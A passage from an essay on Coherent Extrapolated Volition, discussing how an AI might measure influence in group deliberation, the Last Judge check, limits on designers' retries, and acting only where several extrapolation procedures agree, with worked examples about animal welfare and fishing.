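Influence weights are simple to calculate if people average one another's views. If they don't, the AI can change one person's starting view slightly and see how far the group's final view moves. If a change of 0.1 in the missionary's view moves the group's final view by 0.09, the missionary has about 90% of the influence, at least for small changes. The AI would then have to check whether the missionary also has the best arguments.

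Private judgments may change if people know that the AI will ask for them. Arbital's proposal for a contributors' veto deals with a related problem by having the AI remove any worry about the veto from the extrapolated people, so that the prospect of being overruled doesn't influence their conclusions. The same approach could work for a private question after a conversation, but the AI would have to edit people's minds to find out what they think.

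The last check tests whether a minority view lost on its merits. Suppose 5% of people object to keeping animals for food, and after a long conversation almost nobody does. The AI could run the conversation again with half the people holding that view at the start. It would have to keep the available arguments the same, because a larger group might think of better ones. If the view now survives or spreads, the original result depended on how many people held it at the start. This check belongs before aggregation, because numbers are supposed to matter in a vote.

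#### Looking at the result

Designers may also want to see what the procedure recommends, but both looking and not looking carry risks. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who write a CEV procedure. If they looked at the outcome, they might reject it because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. If they refused to look, a programming error might turn their world into paperclips. As a possible compromise, one trusted person, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, could see the outcome and answer only yes or no.

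Repeated attempts weaken this safeguard, since designers who keep adjusting the procedure until they like the answer are in effect choosing the answer. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future; sixteen tries would give four bits. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the one that passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are hidden.

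Designers face less temptation when they check the process than when they check its conclusions, because they can learn that one speaker had 90% of the influence without learning what that speaker wanted. They would be wise to decide in advance what counts as a failure, since someone who dislikes the outcome can always find a conversation that looks unfair.

### Acting only where the orders agree

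If several procedures pass these checks and still disagree, the AI could act only on the conclusions they share. In the example of the three views about animals, different procedures gave animals' interests final weights of 0.45, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.87. The AI could safely stop a practice that is wrong whenever this weight is above 0.3, but it would have to wait if the practice is wrong only above 0.6, because the procedures disagree about that case.

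Yudkowsky mentions, but doesn't specify, a second "order of evaluation", which sounds similar but would work differently. The AI would try it only if varying how far it extrapolates didn't make people's wishes cohere. He also requires that the AI search only a few options, look only for coherence, settle for an adequate result, and never force people to agree, and that a Last Judge check the answer.

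Trying a second order when the first gives no coherent answer makes the AI more likely to act, while requiring two orders to agree makes it less likely. Suppose each order independently gives a coherent answer to half of all questions. An AI that tries one and then the other gets answers to 75% of the questions, but an AI that requires them to agree gets answers to at most 25%.

Adding more procedures makes agreement even rarer. If each of ten procedures independently approves a good action 90% of the time, all ten approve it only about 35% of the time. A badly designed procedure would also get a veto, so designers should include only those they have a reason to trust. Agreement doesn't prove that an action is good, because all the procedures may share the same faulty method of idealization.

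Waiting for the two orders to agree has the same effect in the meantime as accepting one of their answers. Suppose angling comes out wrong under one order and permissible under the other. An AI that does nothing lets the angling continue, just as if it had accepted the second answer. If it instead banned angling until both orders yielded the answer that it was permissible, the fish would be protected in the meantime. The designer could choose whichever option is easier to undo, which seems to favor a temporary ban, since the deaths of the fish can't be undone. But a village that lives by fishing may not survive a long ban, so the designer would also need to know how long the disagreement is likely to last.
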